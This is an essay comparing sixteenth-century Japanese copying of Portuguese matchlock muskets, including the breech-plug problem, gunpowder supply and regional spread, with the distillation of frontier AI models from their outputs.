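# Copying captured guns and distilling AI models: what each kind of imitation transfers

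## Copying a gun from a sample and copying a model from its answers

Reverse engineering and distillation are two ways of copying a technology without its maker's plans. A reverse engineer studies a finished sample to work out how to make it, as Japanese smiths did with European guns in the 1540s. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now distil one another's models by training one model on another's answers.

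The guns reached Japan in 1543, when Portuguese traders took shelter from a storm at Tanegashima, a small island south of Kyushu. The island's lord, Tokitaka, bought two matchlock muskets from them and ordered a local sword maker, Yaita Kinbei, to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT). MLIT's *Lock, Stock, and Barrel* reports that the copies took less than a year and that by the 1550s foundries in many regions were producing hundreds of muskets.

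In 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did something comparable with OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers selected about 5,000 of its answers, translated them with a second OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their paper is one of more than 300 Chinese documents used for Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The team had only some of o1's text output to work from, whereas Yaita had an actual gun.

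### How a matchlock works

To fire many of the earliest guns, the gunner had to put a flame to a small hole at the back of the barrel, which was awkward with a handheld weapon. MLIT's *Matchlock Mechanisms* explains that the matchlock made aiming easier with a spring-loaded arm that brought the fire to the powder when the gunner pulled a trigger.

Three craftsmen worked on a Japanese matchlock. A blacksmith forged the barrel, a woodworker carved the stock (the body that the gunner holds), and a metalworker built the lock (the firing mechanism). To make the barrel, the smith wrapped a sheet of wrought iron around a hardened iron rod and forged it into a seamless tube. He screwed in an iron breech plug to seal the rear end and honed the inside to an even diameter. The plug has to withstand the force of every shot, so a smith who cannot fit one securely cannot make a safe gun.

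The most common gun lock of the sixteenth century was simple and fairly cheap. As MLIT's *Hira-Karakuri* describes it, a U-shaped spring on the outside of a metal plate drives an arm called the serpentine, which grips a slow-burning cord called the match. A lever called the sear holds the serpentine back.

The gun also needs powder and a ball. Gunpowder is a mixture of charcoal, sulphur and saltpetre (potassium nitrate), with saltpetre as the main ingredient. MLIT's *Firing a Matchlock Musket* describes how to load and fire the gun. The gunner pours powder into the muzzle, adds the ball and tamps everything down with a ramrod, then pours finer powder into a small pan on the side of the barrel and shuts the pan's cover. To shoot, the gunner clips the lit match to the serpentine, opens the cover, aims and pulls the trigger. The sear releases the serpentine, the match drops into the pan, and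 the flash passes through a small hole to the main charge, which drives the ball out. If the powder in the pan flares without lighting the main charge, the gun doesn't fire, a failure known as a flash in the pan.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each of its small calculating units affects the next. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A training procedure sets the weights by running examples through the model, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce them. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

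Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, piece by piece, across billions or trillions of examples. For a large model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it treats an instruction as text to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, so it may well continue a question with more questions.

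Later training, or post-training, turns the base model into something people can use. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. They may also have people rank the model's answers, then train it towards the preferred ones. For mathematics and programming they rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the attempts, and training rewards those that succeed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that this method reshapes attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes. This is one reason to train a student model on another model's worked answers, which can bring it to the point where some of its own attempts succeed.

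Models with this training often write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. Developers commonly hide the trace from users or show only a summary.

Most customers use a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, through a paid interface. They send text to the company's computers and get text back, but the weights stay on those computers. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them.

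### Reverse engineering and distillation

*The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* (Samuelson and Scotchmer, 2002) defines the practice broadly, as extracting know-how from something people have made. It divides a copier's work into four stages. The copier notices a product worth copying, takes it apart to learn what it consists of and how it was made, builds and tests prototypes until one is satisfactory, and then brings a product to market. If a prototype fails because the copier missed something, the copier returns to the sample. The copier has to learn how to make the product before producing a satisfactory copy.

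A developer can distill a model without such understanding. The developer puts questions to one model, the teacher, collects its answers, and trains a second model, the student, by adjusting its weights so that it gives similar answers. The student can then do some of what the teacher does, but the developer may have learned nothing about how the teacher's makers built it.

Some writers nonetheless treat distillation as a kind of reverse engineering. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman compare the distiller to a restaurant owner who orders a rival's prized dish hundreds of times until he has worked out the recipe. The analogy describes the access fairly, since a distiller can query a model many times but can't see inside it. It is misleading about the result, because the recipe stands for the research, computing power and data that go into a frontier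 model, and a distiller recovers little of that. The resulting model is more like a cook who makes similar dishes.

The two copiers also start with different things. Yaita could unscrew, measure and cut up a gun. A customer of a paid interface receives only the model's answers and cannot inspect the model, although an answer can contain a full worked solution. Samuelson and Scotchmer observe that much of the know-how behind manufactured goods stays in the factory, whereas digital products carry more of it inside them. A downloadable model fits their account of digital products, at least in that the download includes all the finished weights, but a model behind an interface does not, because the customer never receives the model itself.

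In everyday use, "distillation" means training a model on another model's outputs, whether text or probabilities. In the stricter, original sense, from work by Google researchers in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to its possible outputs. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in the AI newsletter Interconnects, notes that paid interfaces do not reveal enough for this. Outsiders therefore work from the text alone.

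### Buying, stealing, hiring and rediscovering

A country that imports guns has not copied them and needs the seller again when it wants more. A company that pays for answers from a frontier model and uses them in its daily business is in the same position, since it has not copied the model.

Theft can provide things that no sample contains. In AI, the equivalent of stolen plans is what Helen Toner calls algorithmic secrets: training recipes, model designs and practical tips, some of them short enough to fit in one sentence. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) gives the example of an attacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took such information. Stolen weights are more valuable. Toner, who once sat on OpenAI's board, puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes, and whoever steals it gets the model's capabilities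 without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training took. Distillation, she told the senators, cannot steal a model wholesale. Gunsmithing has no equivalent to stolen weights, which will run on any suitable set of chips, because someone who steals a drawing of a musket still has to do all the forging.

A third party may also learn from the makers themselves, who have tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by practice or instruction and cannot fully write down. According to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, the lord of Sendai, in northern Japan, secretly sent craftspeople to the gunmaking village of Kunitomo in the seventeenth century to learn the trade, and then set up his own works. AI companies also gain tacit knowledge when they recruit a rival's researchers.

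Finally, an imitator may know only that something works, but even that is useful. Samuelson and Scotchmer cite Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* for examples of technologies that people reinvented quickly once they knew it could be done. A developer who hears that a rival's model solves olympiad mathematics, and achieves the same by its own methods without using the rival's outputs, has rediscovered the capability.

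American trade-secret law makes some of the same distinctions. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) counts theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage as improper means of getting a secret, and expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. Distillation is hard to classify in these terms. Reuters describes it as not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. In a July 2026 post quoted by Reuters (2026), the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, and spoke of stealing technology. He was alleging covert, large-scale use of Fable's outputs, which does not imply that Moonshot had Fable's weights.

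Imitators often combine these routes, so it is hard to tell which one explains a rival's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. The speed at which the gap has narrowed is consistent with either view.

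### Some harder cases

The Tanegashima guns were bought, although accounts of copied weapons often involve captured ones. A copier can study the metal equally well either way, and open purchase is the usual lawful way for a reverse engineer to get a sample. But a buyer may be able to learn more, because a seller can stay and answer questions. Legend has it that Yaita gave his daughter in marriage to one of the Portuguese in return for the secret of threading the breech plug into the barrel. If anything like that happened, part of the copy came from instruction rather than from the sample.

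Companies also distil their own models. Toner describes how Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way from larger Gemini models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, calls this authorised distillation and distinguishes it from adversarial distillation, which often involves covert access and a breach of the developer's terms. A company distilling its own model can use the teacher's probabilities and internal activity, and nobody is trying to keep it out. Its success is therefore good evidence that capability can pass from one model to another, but weaker evidence about what an outsider can get.

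Training on the outputs of an open-weight model is also distillation, and it is authorised if the licence allows it. Although the developer could download the teacher itself, distilling still makes sense for someone who wants a smaller model that is cheaper to run, or who wants to add one of the teacher's skills to their own model. Running the downloaded model is more like acquiring a finished gun, except that the model can be copied at almost no cost.

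Some developers use another model only to grade answers or clean data. Interconnects takes the broad view that using any synthetic data from a model one does not own is arguably distillation, but calls most such use rather benign. How much the student learns from the teacher depends on what it trains on. If the other model's grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, they shape the student's weights. This is a limited form of distillation, because the student learns the teacher's judgement of answers but has to produce the answers itself. If the other model rewrites documents, the student learns from the teacher's own words, as in ordinary distillation. If it only removes duplicates and garbled pages, the student learns from text that people wrote and takes in very little from the teacher. A raw count of queries to a rival's model includes all these uses, so it is a poor measure of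 how much capability has been transferred.

### Why compare them

The comparison bears on how long a lead in AI can last. When Kimi K3 came out, Axios reported alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington that China appeared to be rapidly erasing America's lead. Wildeford and Bearman think the size of that lead could become decisive, since AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The history of firearms may seem to show that such a lead can't hold, because smiths who had never made a gun needed two samples and less than a year to copy one, and almost anyone with an account can get answers from a frontier model.

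Copying guns is a useful precedent for distilling AI models only to the extent that the two processes are similar. They can be compared on three points. The first is what the copier obtains. A copied musket either fires or does not, whereas a student model may come close to its teacher on some tasks and fall well short on others. The second is what the copier still lacks, which may include materials, tacit knowledge, a strong base model, or the ability to make the next improvement unaided. The third is the barrier to imitation, meaning the access, skill, materials, money and time a copier needs to match the original. The height of this barrier depends a good deal on how strictly one defines "match", because a rough copy can require far fewer resources than a full equal.

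## What two Portuguese guns taught Japanese smiths

Most of what historians know about the copying on Tanegashima comes from the *Teppōki*, or "Account of Firearms", which is still the most detailed account. Nanpo Bunshi, a Zen monk who wrote diplomatic letters for the lords of Satsuma in southern Kyushu, wrote it in 1606, some sixty years after the guns arrived. Tanegashima Hisatoki, whose father Tokitaka had bought the guns, commissioned it. Nanpo therefore had reason to please his patron, but he still recorded that the island's smiths tried to copy the gun and at first could not.

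### The account in the Teppōki

*A Reconsideration of the Introduction of Firearms to Japan* (Murai, 2002) translates the main passages of Nanpo's account. In the autumn of 1543, a large ship came into a bay on Tanegashima carrying more than a hundred people whose speech the islanders could not understand. A Chinese passenger called Gohō and a village headman wrote characters to each other in the sand, and Gohō explained that the strangers were traders. Their two leaders carried a heavy, straight tube, closed at one end, with a small hole in the side for the fire. Tokitaka watched it hit a target, paid a very high price for two, and had a retainer learn from the visitors how to mix the powder. The storm in modern retellings does not appear in Nanpo's account and probably comes from Portuguese accounts of what may have been a different voyage.

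Tokitaka then had several blacksmiths study the guns. They worked for months and got the shape very nearly right, but they did not know how to close one end of the barrel. The next year foreign traders came again with a blacksmith among them, and Tokitaka had a smith named Kinbyōe-no-jō Kiyosada, whom modern accounts call Yaita Kinbei, learn the method. Yaita needed some time to master it, and in a year or so the island had several dozen new guns.

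The familiar version, in which one sword maker copies a musket in under a year, shortens this history and leaves out the other smiths. Nanpo attributes the months of failure to a group of smiths and names Yaita only when he describes the lesson that followed. Murai, following the historian Li Xianzhang, points out that if the ship came in 1543 and the teacher in 1544, the first successful guns date from 1545 at the earliest.

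### What a smith could learn by taking the gun apart

A matchlock comes apart easily because only pins and fitted joints hold the barrel, lock and stock together. Hayashi (林 2024), in *3次元CGによる火縄銃製作の可視化*, describes one from Inoue Sekiemon's workshop in Sakai, which was the model for a computer-graphics reconstruction of how smiths made such guns. That gun is later than the Tanegashima pair, but a smith of the 1540s would have found the same main parts in the earlier guns.

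The stock was the easiest part to copy. A woodworker could trace its outline, cut a channel for the barrel and check the fit by eye.

A metalworker could likewise take the lock apart and copy each piece. He could not see how the original maker had heat-treated the spring, since a badly hardened spring looks like a good one until it breaks or stays bent. But he could test his own spring by fitting it and pulling the trigger, and make another if it failed. Kang (2022), in *The Korean snap matchlock*, describes Malay craftsmen who instead cut their locks from brass because iron rusted in the humidity, and who gave them thick mainsprings, presumably because brass makes poor springs.

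The lock shows that copiers also take over features they didn't choose. European gunsmiths had developed two kinds of matchlock by about 1500. In the sear matchlock, a weak spring holds the burning match away from the powder, and squeezing the trigger lowers it slowly into the pan. In the snap matchlock, a spring drives the match down as soon as the trigger releases it. According to Kang, the snap lock was complex and costly, and European armies dropped it for the simpler sear lock after the mid-1500s. In Japan it remained the normal lock for three centuries. The Tanegashima smiths copied the snap locks they had, and nothing in the record suggests that they compared the two designs.

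The barrel was harder to copy, because a smith could measure its length, bore and thickness and find the touch-hole, pan and sights, but could not tell from these how it had been made. In the later Japanese method, which Hayashi describes, the smith kept the rod inside the tube only while hammering, and took it out each time the barrel went back into the fire. He then ground the inside with a long drill, correcting bends as he went, because a crooked bore shoots badly. Towards the end he packed slips of bamboo and paper beside the drill to fill the remaining gap, and kept grinding until the bore shone like a mirror.

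The Tanegashima smiths seem to have made the tube on their own, by this method or a rougher one. The only difficulty Nanpo reports was with the end of the tube.

### Closing the breech

The rear of a gun barrel must stay shut during firing but open for cleaning. When the powder burns, the gas pushes backwards as hard as it pushes the ball forwards, and a plug that comes loose will fly towards the gunner's face. Black powder also leaves a crust of residue, so after shooting, gunners took the barrel off the stock, removed the plug and cleaned out the inside. Welding the end shut would have held the pressure but prevented this cleaning. A screw plug met both requirements because its thread spread the force over several turns of metal and gunners could still unscrew it.

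But a screw needs two matching threads. The thread on the plug is fairly easy to make, because a smith can see the rod as he files a spiral groove around it. The thread inside the barrel is much harder. The Sakai gun fired a ball about 12 millimetres across, and in a hole not much wider than that, a smith can hardly work a file or see what he is doing. Hayashi writes that nobody in Japan had a technique for cutting threads when the guns arrived. So although Tokitaka's smiths could unscrew the plug and see exactly what they needed, they could not make it.

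No surviving text records what the foreign smith showed Yaita. Hayashi reports several theories and thinks it likely that the early gunsmiths forged the inner thread hot and that later ones cut it with a special tool. Hot forging presumably meant hammering the red-hot end of the barrel around a finished plug, so that the soft iron took the shape of the thread. *Unusual Structure and Fabrication Process of Japanese Matchlock Gun (Hinawajuu)* (Kubota, Mineda and colleagues, 2011) gives some physical evidence for this method. It examined the metal of a gun from the late Edo period, which ended in 1868, and found that the maker had forged the inner thread, which tapered as a result, and had cut the plug's thread from a bar of low-grade steel. So at least some smiths were still forging the thread more than two centuries after Yaita's lesson.

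If this is what the visitor taught, most of the secret was the single idea that the plug can serve as the mould for its own socket. This is conjecture, but it would explain why capable smiths could be stuck for months on something a passing tradesman could show them. The idea was apparently not enough by itself, since Yaita took some time to learn the method even with a teacher.

The screw is an interpretation. In Murai's translation, Nanpo writes only of closing one end of the barrel, and later summaries, such as one from the Nippon Foundation, add a bolt with a screw thread. The interpretation is reasonable because Japanese matchlocks do have screwed plugs. Also, smiths who could weld a barrel could surely have welded a lump of iron into its end, so the step that defeated them was probably harder. Making screwed plugs was not a common skill elsewhere either. According to Kang, Afonso de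 Albuquerque, who governed Portuguese India and reached Goa in 1510, wrote home praising the local smiths because their guns were as good as Bohemian ones and also had screwed breech plugs.

The legend about Yaita's daughter differs from Nanpo's chronicle, in which the teacher is a blacksmith and Tokitaka arranges the lesson. In both, a foreigner teaches the method, but the legend doesn't strengthen the evidence for this because it may well be based on the chronicle.

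### How the skill reached Negoro, Sakai and Kunitomo

Gunmaking spread beyond Tanegashima, and the stories of the three best-known centres differ on whether their smiths learned from the guns themselves or from people who already knew the work.

Negoro was a temple community in what is now Wakayama Prefecture. According to the Nippon Foundation's summary of the *Teppōki*, a priest called Suginobō came from there to ask for firearms, and Tokitaka gave him one gun and taught him to use it. MLIT instead says that Tsuda Kenmotsu, a gunner from a Negoro family who lived for a time on Tanegashima, bought one of the original pair in 1543 and hired swordsmiths back home to copy it. In both accounts, the gun left with someone who could shoot it but without a gunsmith. If MLIT's date is right, it left the island before the foreign smith arrived, and the Negoro smiths would have faced the breech problem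 without a teacher. Neither account explains how they solved it.

Tachibanaya Matasaburō, a merchant from Sakai, stayed on Tanegashima for a year or two to learn how to make guns. Back home he was nicknamed "Gun Mata", and his gunworks became one of the two largest in the country. He could have bought a gun and left, so the length of his stay suggests that there was much to learn besides how to make the breech.

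Kunitomo, an inland village near Lake Biwa, would be the best example of copying from a sample alone, but the evidence is weak. According to MLIT, Tokitaka presented a gun to the shogun, Ashikaga Yoshiharu, who sent it to the village's blacksmiths and ordered them to copy it. Murase (村瀬) points out in a student thesis, *鉄砲の伝来と国友を中心とした伝播*, that Nanpo does not mention Kunitomo. The village has its own chronicle from 1633, but Tsumura (2024), in *A Ship Arrived from an Unknown Country on a Fire-Bird Day*, finds that it follows the *Teppōki* even in the dialogue, with some additions. The chronicle also dates the arrival of the guns to 1539.

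Later episodes also suggest that people were a better source of knowledge than guns. The lord of Sendai secretly sent craftspeople to Kunitomo, though he could have had them study any number of muskets at home. When Japan invaded Korea in the 1590s, the Koreans and their Chinese allies studied captured muskets and also questioned Japanese prisoners, according to Murai (2016), in *The Introduction of Musket to Japan and the Influence of Wakō-Pirates*.

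Nanpo does tell one story of learning by imitation. According to him, a Tanegashima retainer named Matsushita Gorōsaburō was blown ashore in eastern Japan on the way back from China and fired his gun in front of the locals. They learned to shoot by watching him, and guns spread from there through the Kantō region. Shooting, however, is a very different skill from forging a barrel. Murai also doubts the story, because Matsushita appears in no other source and gunners in the Kantō first used firearms in the 1560s, well after those in Kyushu and around Kyoto.

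### Regional styles and improvements

The copies soon differed from place to place. MLIT describes Satsuma guns as long and slender, with an internal lock spring and mostly iron mechanisms. Negoro smiths made large-calibre weapons with octagonal barrels and brass locks. Sakai produced most of the ornate guns for warlords, while Bizen, on the Inland Sea, sold plain and durable ones. Kunitomo's smiths changed the design more than most, gradually making barrels narrower and lighter. They also began to use screws in their locks, although Japanese gunsmiths had once been unable to make screw threads.

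Smiths also strengthened the barrel. An ordinary soldier's gun had a barrel made from a single sheet of iron. For a better one, the smith wound strips of metal around the tube and welded them on, and the most expensive barrels had a double winding of the steel used in samurai swords, according to MLIT's *カラクリ、銃床、銃身*, the Japanese text of *Lock, Stock, and Barrel*. The steel came from the sword makers' own tradition, but the origin of the winding is less clear. Turkish and Goan smiths also wrapped barrels, so Japanese smiths may have seen the pattern on an imported gun, heard about it from a visitor, or developed it themselves.

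By the later Edo period, the Inoue workshop in Sakai and its suppliers no longer needed a sample gun to copy. The workshop forged barrels and assembled guns, and had neighbouring craftsmen make the locks and stocks from drawings, as Hayashi describes.

All these improvements stayed within the matchlock design. Japanese gunsmiths did not develop the flintlock, the percussion cap or the breech-loading cartridge. The civil wars ended in the early seventeenth century, the shogunate restricted gunmaking, and demand fell, which would have discouraged inventors however well they understood the weapon. The lack of new designs therefore does not show that people who learn by copying can only refine what they copy. While the wars lasted, Japanese smiths improved the musket and commanders learned to use it in organised groups, and by the 1590s it frightened both Korea and China.

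### How far to trust the record

Conlan (2003), reviewing Olof Lidin's book on Tanegashima, argues that neither the *Teppōki* nor the Tanegashima family's genealogy can simply be trusted. Lidin supposed that both drew on a lost house chronicle, but Conlan objects that Lidin offers no proof it existed.

Tsumura has since found better evidence for an early source. East Asian calendars named each day from a repeating cycle of sixty, which ran on regardless of months and years, as weekdays do. Month lengths varied and calendar makers added an extra month every two or three years, so nobody could work out the name of a past day without that year's calendar, and people did not normally keep old ones. Nanpo calls the day the ship arrived, the twenty-fifth of the eighth month, a fire-bird day. In that century, that date fell on a fire-bird day only in 1543. Tsumura concludes that Nanpo must have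 had a record from that year, probably a log or a diary.

This argument strongly supports the date and outline of the ship's visit. It gives less support to the story of the smiths, which covers the following two years and has no such dates.

It also counts against Murai's proposal to move the first visit back to 1542, published in the journal of the Toyo Bunko, a research library in Tokyo. Murai wanted to reconcile the *Teppōki* with European reports of two Portuguese voyages, and to leave time for the islanders to make the gun that Matsushita supposedly took to China in 1544. He conceded that the second reason fails if Matsushita never existed. The choice of year matters little for the history of the copying, because either way the smiths had the guns for about a year before anyone taught them.

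Udagawa Takehisa (宇田川), a historian of firearms, makes a more serious challenge in *ふたたび鉄炮伝来論*. He treats the *Teppōki* as a tribute that credits Tokitaka with all the later success of guns in Japan, and he distrusts its story of how they spread from Tanegashima to Sakai, Negoro and the Kantō. He argues that wakō, the pirates and smugglers of the East China Sea, brought guns to many places in western Japan in several waves. Murai replies that this is possible but that Udagawa has no documented case of it. Udagawa relies on Chinese and Korean mentions of "fire cannon" in the 1540s and 1550s, but Murai maintains that the term meant an older type of Chinese firearm.

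Murai's argument seems stronger, although missing documents are weak evidence about smugglers. Some people in Japan had certainly come across firearms earlier. Conlan cites a diary in which an official from the Ryukyu kingdom, in what is now Okinawa, startled bystanders in Kyoto with a gun in 1466. If Udagawa is right, smiths outside Tanegashima had other guns to study and perhaps other teachers, which further weakens the claim that Japan learned gunmaking from two samples.

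The two "Portuguese" guns that Tokitaka bought were probably made in Asia, by workshops that had copied and altered a European design. The firearms specialist Tokoro Shōkichi compared early Tanegashima guns with others around the world and found that their firing mechanism matched guns from Malacca and Java, not European ones. Udagawa takes this as a sign that pirates brought them. Tsumura replies that the Portuguese had held Malacca since 1511, so they would have had Malaccan guns to sell. According to Kang, Portugal had bought thousands of Bohemian matchlocks and taken the design to Goa, where local craftsmen combined the snap lock with a U-shaped spring and a barrel forged in the Turkish manner. Only one surviving handgun is attributed to Portuguese Goa, which is little evidence for this account, but Japanese locks usually have the same U-shaped spring.

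Nanpo's figure of several dozen guns in a year or so is far more believable than that of the Portuguese adventurer Fernão Mendes Pinto, especially as Nanpo had every reason to make the Tanegashima family's achievement sound large. Pinto claimed to have been among the first visitors, and the extract from his *Travels* in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Firearms Came to Japan* (1989) puts more than six hundred guns on the island within five and a half months. By Nanpo's account, the smiths could not yet close a barrel at that point. Most historians think Pinto was not on the ship, and his own book places him in China or Burma at about that time. The next firm evidence dates from 1563. Conlan counts at least twenty-five documents that describe gunshot wounds, and the earliest of those wounds is from that year.

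### Sample, instruction and existing craft

The smiths learned the design from the guns alone: the proportions of the barrel, the layout of the lock, the shape of the stock, and the use of a plug to close the rear end. They also copied the snap lock, whether or not it was the best choice. After some months, they had made an object that looked very much like a gun but that nobody could use as one.

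The smiths learned how to close the breech through instruction. This was a small part of the work, and they might have worked it out themselves in time, as those at Negoro or Kunitomo perhaps did. But in the only detailed account, they failed until someone showed them how. The Sakai merchant's long stay on the island suggests that personal teaching still mattered after the smiths knew how to close the breech.

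Most of the labour in making a musket was work that Japanese craftsmen already knew how to do. They could weld iron, judge its heat by eye, file metal to fit and carve wood to match. Chroniclers had little reason to mention these skills, because the smiths had not learned them from the traders or the guns. The skills are easier to notice now that some have been lost. Sword forging survives in Japan, but the gunsmiths turned to knives and tools after 1868, and nobody today has inherited their trade. In the early nineteenth century, a gunsmith named Kunitomo Ikkansai wrote a manual that gave materials, dimensions and methods in enough detail for other smiths of the time to follow. Hayashi doubts that anyone could fully reproduce the work from it today, because so much depended on experience. Even with the manual, surviving guns and advice from working smiths, Hayashi could not establish how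 the gunsmiths wound three metres of hot iron strip around a barrel.

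## What a captured gun does not contain

Tokitaka bought two guns, and the visitors also taught one of his retainers to mix powder. The retainer could not have learned the recipe by studying the guns. A captured gun comes with at most the few charges its owner was carrying, and without the people who made it or the training of the soldiers who fired it. Copiers in Korea, China, North America and West Africa all had to supply some of what was missing, with very different success.

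### Powder, shot and match

A musket lasts for years, but every shot uses up powder and lead. A matchlock gunner used a little saltpetre even while waiting to fire, because Kang describes the match as a cord saturated with it.

It is easy to estimate what a small force needed. Suppose 1,000 musketeers fire 50 shots each from guns like the one from Sakai, whose 12-millimetre ball would weigh about 10 grams in lead. Assume 6 grams of powder per shot, including the priming in the pan, although real charges varied with the gun and the quality of the powder. For the mixture, take the nineteenth-century West African recipe in Martin Legassick's *Firearms, Horses and Samorian Army Organization 1870–1898* (1966), which was seven parts saltpetre to two of charcoal and one of sulphur. Then:

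1,000 muskets × 50 shots × 6 g = 300 kg of powder

300 kg × 0.7 = 210 kg of saltpetre

The force would also need 60 kg of charcoal, 30 kg of sulphur and about half a tonne of lead. Earlier European powder had less saltpetre, and the weakest mixture Legassick mentions, at 4:2:1, would reduce the saltpetre needed to about 170 kg. Two or three packhorses could carry either amount. But fifty shots do not last long in a war, and the army would need the same amount again for the next campaign, and more for practice.

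Charcoal was easy to make, and anyone who could melt lead could cast a ball, though someone had to mine the lead or ship it in. Saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder, was harder to get. *Rusticall chymistry*, a study of saltpetre in seventeenth-century English farming, explains that it forms in soil where bacteria feed on dung and urine. Roger Bacon and other European scholars named it as an ingredient of gunpowder in the mid-thirteenth century, but none of them described how to obtain it. *Microbial Community Structure of Relict Niter-Beds Previously Used for Saltpeter Production* (Narihiro, Tamaki and colleagues, 2014) dates the first description of a niter-bed, a heap of soil and waste for producing saltpetre, to a German military manual of 1405. For about 150 years, then, a reader could have learned that gunpowder contained saltpetre without learning how to get it, though Europeans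 may well have been making or importing it without writing about it.

Japan did develop its own supply of saltpetre. Narihiro and colleagues studied soil from beneath farmhouses in Shirakawa-gō, a mountain district where people made saltpetre for military use between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. The villagers had little farmland, so they raised silkworms in their lofts. Under the floor they mixed soil with silkworm droppings, human urine and the stems of millet, buckwheat and tobacco. Microbes slowly turned the ammonia in this waste into nitrate. The villagers then washed the nitrate out with water and added wood ash to remove unwanted minerals. The process required no rare materials, but people had to know it and keep it going, and they could not have learned it by examining a musket.

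Traders were another source. Murai argues that Gohō, the Chinese passenger who wrote in the sand on Tanegashima, was the smuggler Wang Zhi. According to a Chinese work of 1562, Wang Zhi built a large ship in Guangdong in 1540 and spent five or six years carrying contraband, including saltpetre and sulphur, to Japan, Siam and beyond. If Murai is right, the man who vouched for the gun sellers also traded in ingredients for gunpowder. The Chinese text does not record how much saltpetre Wang Zhi landed in Japan, so it is evidence that the trade existed but does not show that Japanese gunners depended on it.

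Korea, by contrast, had made gunpowder since the 1370s, when an officer named Ch'oe Musŏn bribed a Chinese merchant for the recipe, and its forces had used cannon ever since. Yet it apparently had more to learn about gunpowder once it wanted an army of musketeers. After Japan invaded in 1592, King Sŏnjo repeatedly ordered his commanders to keep Japanese prisoners alive so that Korean artisans could learn how they made powder as well as muskets, according to Kang's undergraduate thesis, *Big Heads, Bird Guns and Gunpowder Bellicosity* (2013). Korean artisans also experimented with saltpetre themselves. Kang's article on that work, *Cooking Niter, Prototyping Nature* (2022), covers 1592 to 1635, so the experiments went on long after the Japanese had left.

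Gun owners in early America also depended on outside supplies of gunpowder. The Panorama's *What a Historical Analysis of Gunpowder Can Teach Us about Gun Culture* (2023) argues that scarcity made them careful about when they fired.

### Smiths with the right craft and the wrong one

Koreans obtained muskets decades before the invasion but copied them badly. UCLA's *The Korean Military Revolution*, a student essay that summarises Kang's research, explains that cannon makers made the copies in the mid-sixteenth century. They cast the barrels in bronze, as they would a cannon, although the originals were forged from iron. The copies had much the same shape as the originals but lacked important parts and were liable to burst.

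These men knew a great deal about guns, probably more than Tokitaka's blacksmiths on Tanegashima did, but their experience was in casting. Tokitaka's blacksmiths had never made a gun, yet they could forge a good iron tube and needed help only with the breech plug. So a copier's existing craft can mislead as well as help, especially when the new object looks like a small version of something familiar.

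After 1592 Korean smiths switched to forging iron. By then they had seen what Japanese muskets could do, and they had teachers. One was Kim Ch'ungsŏn, a Japanese soldier who changed sides and taught Korean artisans to make both guns and powder. Kang thinks he most likely came from a musket-making guild. For *Reverse engineering as history and method* (2022), Kang took a Korean musket apart and found a snap lock identical to the Japanese one, made by people who had mastered the technique. A surviving gun can show how well its makers understood the design, but not how much they learned from captured guns and how much from men like Kim.

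Equipping an army also takes much more than making one good musket. *Crafting Knowledge* (Kang 2020) describes how Korean military workshops used drawings, models, written notes and numerical specifications to pass a design from one maker to another. The artisans developed this practice, and their supervising officers later adapted it. In the seventeenth century, Dutch castaways brought European muskets, and Korean blacksmiths copied those too.

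Ming China had less trouble with its first European guns. In the 1520s its arsenals began to copy captured Portuguese breech-loading cannon, which suited founders who already cast guns in bronze. Chinese matchlocks came later and are usually traced to weapons that government forces captured in 1548 at Shuangyu, an island off Zhejiang where Portuguese and Chinese smugglers traded. Yu Sŏngnyong, Korea's chief minister during the Japanese invasion, likewise said that the Chinese had learned about muskets from pirates in Zhejiang.

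The raid also took prisoners. Kang writes that the governor, Zhu Wan, learned from captured pirates that Portugal was far across the outer sea, not near Malacca as Chinese officials had supposed. If the prisoners answered questions about geography, someone could have asked them about guns too, so even in this case the guns may not have been copied from the object alone.

By 1598 the Chinese had moved well beyond copying, though this was half a century after the raid on Shuangyu. That year the firearms expert Zhao Shizhen published a manual with drawings of Turkish, European, Goan and Japanese muskets, along with hybrids of his own design. Zhao could compare several locks, whereas the smiths on Tanegashima had reproduced whichever one they had.

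Native North Americans used guns for far longer without making them. *Shot through with Contradictions* (Silverman, 2018) describes how guns, powder and shot became military necessities for them. One reviewer of Silverman's *Thundersticks* (2016) writes that no Native society could produce guns or gunpowder. The most likely reason is that they had no tradition of smelting iron, so they lacked the trades that Japanese gunmaking grew out of. Some Native smiths learned to cast bullets and mend guns, but repairs such as replacing a broken spring don't require the ability to forge a barrel.

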